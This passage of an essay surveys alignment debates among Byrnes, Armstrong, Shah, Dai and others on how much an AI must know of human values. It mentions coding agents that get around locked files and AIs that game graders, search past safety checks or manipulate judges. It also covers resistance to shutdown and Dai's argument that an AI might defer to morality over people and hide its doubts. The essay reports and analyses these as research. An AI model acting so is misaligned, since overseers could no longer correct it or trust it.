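### Staying within what people accept

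Byrnes agrees that nobody sensible would build a powerful AI with no connection to human values, but he denies that such an AI needs all of them. He compares two instructions that Alice might give a personal assistant. In the first, she asks the assistant to help as much as possible without doing anything she would find catastrophic, and adds that doing nothing is always fine. In the second, she asks the assistant to turn her preferences into a utility function and maximise it in every situation, however bizarre.

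Byrnes thinks a person could follow the first instruction quite safely by acting only when several kinds of evidence agreed, such as seeing Alice do something similar and asking her about it. Under the second instruction, one misunderstanding could be disastrous.

Armstrong objected that an AI that knows which trade-offs are acceptable in making a cup of tea already knows nearly everything it would need for full alignment. In reply, Byrnes distinguishes teaching an AI a concept from making it care about that concept. An AI could learn what people widely regard as acceptable by watching a lot of YouTube videos, and more complicated norms would take more videos. But he expects that designers would need the same effort to make the AI want to stay within those norms, however complicated the norms were.

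This helps the calendar assistant a good deal. Its two years of records contain nothing about privacy, but an assistant built on a language model would have learned from its general training that people often keep illnesses to themselves. Shah pointed out in 2021 that GPT-3 already contained a lot of knowledge about human values, and that developers would struggle to keep it out of a more capable system.

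Getting a system to act on what it knows is harder. The coding agents had presumably learned what a lock is for, but they got around locked files anyway. Byrnes's case depends on the effort of making an AI care staying constant, and he gives no evidence that it does.

In his design, the AI may act only if its plan is less than 1% similar to each of several forbidden things, such as causing destruction, displeasing its supervisor or changing its own motivation. If no plan qualifies, it does nothing.

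Armstrong tested this with a difficult case in which an AI knows that its actions will determine which of two new AI designs gets deployed. Either design would take the world somewhere unfamiliar. Byrnes would add "pushing the world into uncharted territory" to the forbidden list. If the AI also wanted to solve global warming, and its only good plan led into uncharted territory, it would have a reason to consult a person. This answer is sensible if the AI can recognise uncharted territory and the person has some basis for choosing. But if one design will be deployed even when the AI does nothing, the AI can't keep the world in familiar territory by stopping.

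In a follow-up post, *Are there alternative to solving value transfer and extrapolation?* (2021), Armstrong objects that an AI could behave in ordinary ways, with ordinary results, and still do something terrible. For example, it might make a video to persuade someone to follow a reasonable plan, and choose colours that happen to hypnotise that viewer. Anyone else who checked the video would see nothing wrong.

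Byrnes replied that this depends on what does the checking. If people grade the AI's actions and training rewards high grades, he agrees that it may learn only to look acceptable. He had in mind an AI that compares its own understanding of its whole plan with its concept of acceptable behaviour. That AI would know it had picked the colours to hypnotise someone, which clearly doesn't fit the concept.

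This answers the example, but the check must also work when a system searches for plans that pass it. A commenter warned that such a search would find plans that violate criteria nobody had written down. Suppose the check wrongly clears one harmful plan in a million. A system that considers a thousand harmful plans will probably find none that pass, but one that considers a billion will find about a thousand, and will choose one of them if it serves the goal better than any harmless plan. Byrnes's check is therefore much safer in a system that mostly considers ordinary plans.

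### Asking as a good assistant would

Shah wants an AI to do what a well-motivated person would do in its position. Given the two AI designs, it would tell people truthfully what each would lead to and ask which they wanted. If it could predict that their answer would depend on the order of its questions, it would ask how they wanted to be asked. If that didn't settle the matter, it could choose at random or take an average. He expects most failures caused by not knowing some human value to be unlikely, avoidable by asking, or not very important.

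Armstrong replies that even deciding when to ask takes knowledge of values. "Shall I move six centimetres to the right?" is usually a pointless question, but it matters a great deal if a cat is trapped between the robot and the wall. The robot must also work out what an answer implies about the person's values, and Armstrong and Mindermann showed that it can't do this from observation alone.

The AI also needs a rule for when to take Shah's further step of asking people how they want to be asked. It could do so whenever it is able to get the person to give any answer it likes. But a very capable AI might be able to do that with every question, so it would have to discuss how to ask even before an action as small as moving six centimetres.

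Armstrong also imagines an AI whose only aim is to meet a requirement for human feedback, and which might fill the universe with imitation people who give it feedback forever. He concludes that Shah's proposal depends on the AI being "well-motivated", and suspects that this requires the AI to have many more human values than people usually assume. Shah, like Christiano, treats wanting to help as separate from knowing what would help, so he doesn't accept that wanting to help requires so much of that knowledge.

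### Helping an alien

Shah's best argument for that separation is that people already help each other without knowing what the other person would value after long reflection. He thinks a person could even help an alien, making mistakes but presumably no catastrophic ones. He makes an exception for aliens with very strange values, such as one for whom the worst possible thing is for anyone ever to say a certain word, but he thinks human values have a very different structure.

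Armstrong doubts that Alice could help an alien that is different enough from humans. She would need a theory of mind for it, meaning an understanding of how its words and actions reflect what it thinks and wants. Without one, she would only be projecting human assumptions onto it. Shah agrees, and says she should learn one first and be very conservative until she has.

Armstrong then wrote a story about how that learning might fail. An alien called aAlice studies people and notices that what they say depends on whether they are in public or private, and whether they are emotional or calm. Among her own species, emotional public statements are the sincere ones, so she assumes the same of us. She finds plenty of support for this. For example, people praise the powerful in public and mock them in private, but their servile behaviour matches the praise.

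If we calmly take her aside to correct her, she politely agrees and ignores us, because she thinks calm private statements mean nothing. If we stage an emotional public correction, it looks forced. She correctly concludes that emotional statements don't count when people have planned them calmly, and this makes her even harder to correct.

Some readers were unconvinced. One expected an alien in her position to be too uncertain to act. Armstrong replied that she might predict human behaviour extremely well and so have little reason for doubt. Another reader pointed out that designers have to give an AI some labelled examples of good and bad, and that it could use those to work out which statements to trust. Armstrong accepts that a few key assumptions might be enough, but offers his story as a warning that we may need stronger ones than we expect.

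The story also shows a problem with Shah's advice to be conservative while learning. On a strange planet, Alice would probably keep quiet and touch nothing, but that is a human idea of good behaviour, and her hosts might take her silence as a threat. Shah's advice requires only that her early mistakes be survivable and that she notice them, but in the story she survives her mistakes without ever noticing them.

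The two sides ended the exchange closer than their first statements suggest. Armstrong writes that everyone involved agrees an AI can be aligned without knowing all human values, if it starts with enough "structural assumptions" to work out the rest when needed. Shah thinks a well-defined system of human feedback could be one of those assumptions. Armstrong thinks feedback works best when the AI is already well aligned, and suggests combining it with other ways of learning values, so that what the AI learns helps it ask better questions and the answers teach it more.

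### People who don't know their own values

Wei Dai, who writes about AI safety and philosophy, raised a different problem for Shah. An assistant that asks people what they want relies on their answers, but people may be wrong about their own values or easily misled about them.

In one of Dai's examples, a friend sends you a new moral argument that bears on a decision you are about to make. Your AI can't tell whether a hostile AI has manipulated your friend and is now trying to manipulate you. Shah's AI would explain the worry and let you decide whether to read the message. Dai replied that unless AI systems can distinguish well-intentioned philosophy from philosophy written to persuade, incautious people will be manipulated and cautious people will lose the chance to discuss philosophy with anyone else.

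Shah suggested that the AI could warn you that the message looked one-sided and offer counterarguments. Dai answered that bad counterarguments can persuade people too. Your friends might stop sending you arguments because they fear your AI would talk you into the opposite view.

They also disagreed about people who ask an AI to make them permanently faithful to a religion or cause. Shah thought this would do no great harm if only a few people did it. Dai expected it to spread, because groups reward displays of loyalty and members would copy whoever gained status that way. Shah thought people who wanted status would prefer to stay flexible, since groups change which values they reward.

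Shah then narrowed his claim, saying he had meant failures in which the AI doesn't know which outcomes a person would want. For example, it might wrongly guess that she would rather stay on Earth than explore space, and make that choice irreversible. Threats are different because the victim knows that the threatened outcome is bad.

Dai replied that people who are unsure of their values are easier to threaten. Suppose someone demands most of your resources and threatens to create vast numbers of suffering simulated people if you refuse. If you were certain that happiness can outweigh suffering, you could keep the resources and use them to create a larger number of happy people, but the threat has more force if you suspect that only suffering counts. Shah conceded that full knowledge of human values would help here in a way that an AI's good intentions wouldn't.

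Much of their remaining disagreement was about probabilities. Shah guessed, with numbers he called "very fake", that AI systems with the wrong aims were 100 times more likely than AI persuasion to threaten humanity's future. Dai put the ratio between 1 and 5. Shah considered the risk from persuasion lower because people would have to use AI to persuade each other on a large scale, defences would have to fail, and the result would have to be catastrophic.

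In December 2025, Dai argued that an AI's philosophical competence might conflict with alignment. Philosophers haven't settled what values are, so a competent AI should be unsure too. If there is an objective morality, the AI may have reason to follow it instead of people. Dai concludes that such an AI should keep its options open while it works on the question, as he thinks a competent person should. Training it to serve people without reservation might distort its reasoning, or teach it to hide its doubts. He sees a similar conflict with corrigibility, because the AI would have to accept correction from people who were wrong about very important matters.

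Uncertainty may not make a system safe, because an AI that is humble about human values might also be unsure whether it should defer to humans at all. Dai assumes that an AI's philosophical beliefs can affect its motives, and is still unsure how much weight to give the argument. One commenter suggested avoiding the conflict by giving philosophical research to systems that don't act on it, and using separate tools that simply follow instructions. In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad mention but set aside another reason an AI might not simply adopt human values: AI systems with moral status may be owed some autonomy in choosing their own.

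### Doing nothing, asking and waiting

Byrnes relies on inaction as a safe default but accepts that it isn't safe everywhere. People would be responsible for keeping such an AI away from jobs like driving a car or running the electric grid, where stopping can kill someone. This replaces thousands of small judgements about values with one large one that a person can make in advance.

Even in an office, inaction isn't neutral. If the assistant doesn't answer the client who wants to meet on Thursday, the client may assume the time suits everyone and turn up. Silence can also reveal information. If the assistant normally explains why the manager is busy, and says nothing only on days when she has a medical appointment, an observant client could work out what the silence means.

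An agent that is still learning its values may gain by asking leading questions. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) gives an example of an "indifferent" agent without that motive. But the wording of such an agent's questions can still influence the answers. "Shall I explain why you can't come?" and "Shall I tell him about the oncology clinic?" may describe the same message, and the manager could easily say yes to the first and no to the second.

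Byrnes proposed that the AI press a button that sends people a record of its internal state, instead of wording a question itself. People would inspect the record and adjust the AI's motivation. This would prevent the AI from phrasing a leading question, but people would need tools to understand the record.

The faster an AI system works, the more it is slowed, proportionally, by waiting for answers. Suppose a task takes 1,000 steps of ten seconds each, or 2.8 hours. If an agent asks about ten of the steps and waits an hour for each answer, it needs 12.8 hours, more than four times as long. A successor ten times as fast could finish in 17 minutes without asking, but would need over ten hours if it asked the same questions, 37 times as long. A developer whose competitors don't wait will be under pressure to make its agents ask less.

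Dai described a version of this pressure in which AI systems merge to coordinate better, and the merged system uses a weighted average of their owners' utility functions. Anyone who believed their values were easy to write down could join at once and gain an advantage, and more careful people might have to follow or fall behind. Shah found this plausible, but thought AI systems could combine people's interests without complete utility functions. For example, each person might get points in proportion to their resources and spend them to influence particular decisions.

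Shah also expected laws and social norms to solve some of these problems. Dai was less hopeful, because governments hadn't managed even the fairly simple step of stockpiling good respirators before COVID and posting them to everyone.

### Basic rights as a smaller set of things to know

If every developer had to follow the same limits, careful developers would be at less of a disadvantage. *Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation* (Bajgar and Horenovsky, 2023) proposes limits that could serve both as law and as a technical constraint. Negative rights, such as the rights to life and property, protect people from interference, whereas positive rights entitle them to something, such as education. An AI would pursue whatever goal its owner chose, as long as it respected the negative rights that countries already broadly agree on.

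The AI would work out what a right requires by predicting whether a particular system of courts or commissions would allow its plan. It could learn this from human feedback, statutes and past cases, including more than 60,000 judgements of the European Court of Human Rights. It would block any plan whose risk to rights was above a threshold. Bajgar and Horenovsky set this threshold extremely low but not at zero, because almost every action carries some risk and a threshold of zero would prevent the system from doing almost anything. A penalty would still discourage risks below the threshold.

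Their penalty formula appears to contain a mistake. For a right that the system should respect with probability p, they suggest a penalty of R ÷ p, where R is the most the system can earn from its task. If R is 10 points and p is 99%, the penalty is about 10.1 points. A plan that earned all 10 points but had a 90% chance of infringing the right would still average about 0.9 points, so the system would prefer it to earning nothing. Dividing by 1 − p instead gives a penalty of 1,000 points, and the system would then reject any plan with more than a 1% chance of infringing the right. The threshold would block the riskiest plans with either formula.

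When the system is unsure, it should prefer solutions that people have used and approved before, or ones it is very confident are permissible. Otherwise, it should find a clearly permissible alternative or ask for help. Bajgar and Horenovsky allow inaction only "in cases where this is safe". They suggest applying Cohen and Hutter's pessimism twice, by assuming the strictest plausible reading of each right and the worst plausible consequences of each plan.

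The proposal reduces how much a system must know, but the system still has to weigh values against each other. Most rights are principles that courts balance case by case, and nobody can say in advance whether free speech or privacy will prevail. Bajgar and Horenovsky hope that an AI could learn to imitate this balancing. This partly supports Armstrong's point, though the system would learn from written decisions, which are far easier to collect than information about everything people value.

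Rights also leave out much of what people care about. If the agreed list included privacy, it might stop the calendar assistant from naming the clinic, but no court would forbid the assistant from filling the manager's free afternoons with meetings. Bajgar and Horenovsky acknowledge that AI could respect every right and still fall far short of what people want. The list might not help with Armstrong's two AI designs either, if neither clearly infringed anyone's rights.

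An AI that aims to satisfy judges also has a reason to manipulate them, which Bajgar and Horenovsky call one of their main open problems. One possible remedy is to let later judges increase an earlier penalty, since they would have better tools and more evidence of the consequences. The competitive benefit is uncertain too, since a country might ignore the rules, and the proposal covers only civilian AI.

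### What each side would have to show

To make his case, Armstrong would need to describe a failure that common norms and a willingness to ask wouldn't prevent. He writes that if an AI relying on human feedback caused a disaster, we could probably trace it to a misread answer or a manipulative question, and so to a failure of alignment. That may be true, but if every disaster counts as a failure to understand values, no disaster could be evidence against his view, so he would have to say beforehand how much knowledge of values is enough.

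Byrnes would have to show that an AI's concept of acceptable behaviour still works when the AI searches through far more plans than people can imagine. Shah would have to show that people's answers remain their own when the AI asking them can predict what they will say.

Developers could test part of this now by training several assistants on data stripped of everything about privacy, varying how much the data included about other values, and counting how often each assistant revealed a secret without asking. The results would support Byrnes and Shah if general norms were enough to prevent nearly all disclosures, and Armstrong if disclosures stopped only when the developers restored the privacy data. Removing every trace of privacy from the data would be hard, and the results might not apply to much more capable systems.

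Participants in this debate use the word "safe" differently, and experiments can't settle what it means. Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, calls an AI safe if it follows instructions without going rogue, for example by resisting shutdown or taking over the world. He accepts that slightly wrong values could ruin the future if an AI pursued them single-mindedly over the long term, but says we needn't build such AI systems. In his view, a safe AI mainly has to refuse rogue actions in the situations it actually encounters, and its reasons for refusing could be quite alien. He compares this to image classifiers that are reliable enough to be useful even though they can be fooled by unusual images that wouldn't fool a person.

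Carlsmith admits that an AI with some long-term goals might find a harmful plan that its scruples don't quite rule out. He also thinks depending on alien motives in systems smarter than people would be extremely dangerous. In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, he says a solution must both avoid disaster and give people access to the main benefits of superintelligent AI.

| What "safe" could mean | What the system must recognise | Is it safe to name the clinic? |
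|---|---|---|
| It never goes rogue (Carlsmith) | Attempts to escape human control | Yes |
| It infringes no basic right (Bajgar and Horenovsky) | What a court would forbid | No, if the list protects medical privacy |
| It avoids even borderline unacceptable acts (Byrnes) | Common norms and its supervisor's likely objections | No |
| It also protects people from losing or corrupting their values (Dai) | Which influences on people are legitimate | No, and a leading question about it might be unsafe too |

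The definitions can conflict even when everyone agrees on the facts. Suppose an AI truthfully explains the two AI designs and people choose the first, but they would have chosen the second if the AI had presented the same facts in a different order. By Carlsmith's definition, the AI has behaved safely as long as it doesn't resist their decision. Someone who shares Dai's concerns would still want to know whether the decision was really theirs, and couldn't find out by watching the AI more closely.
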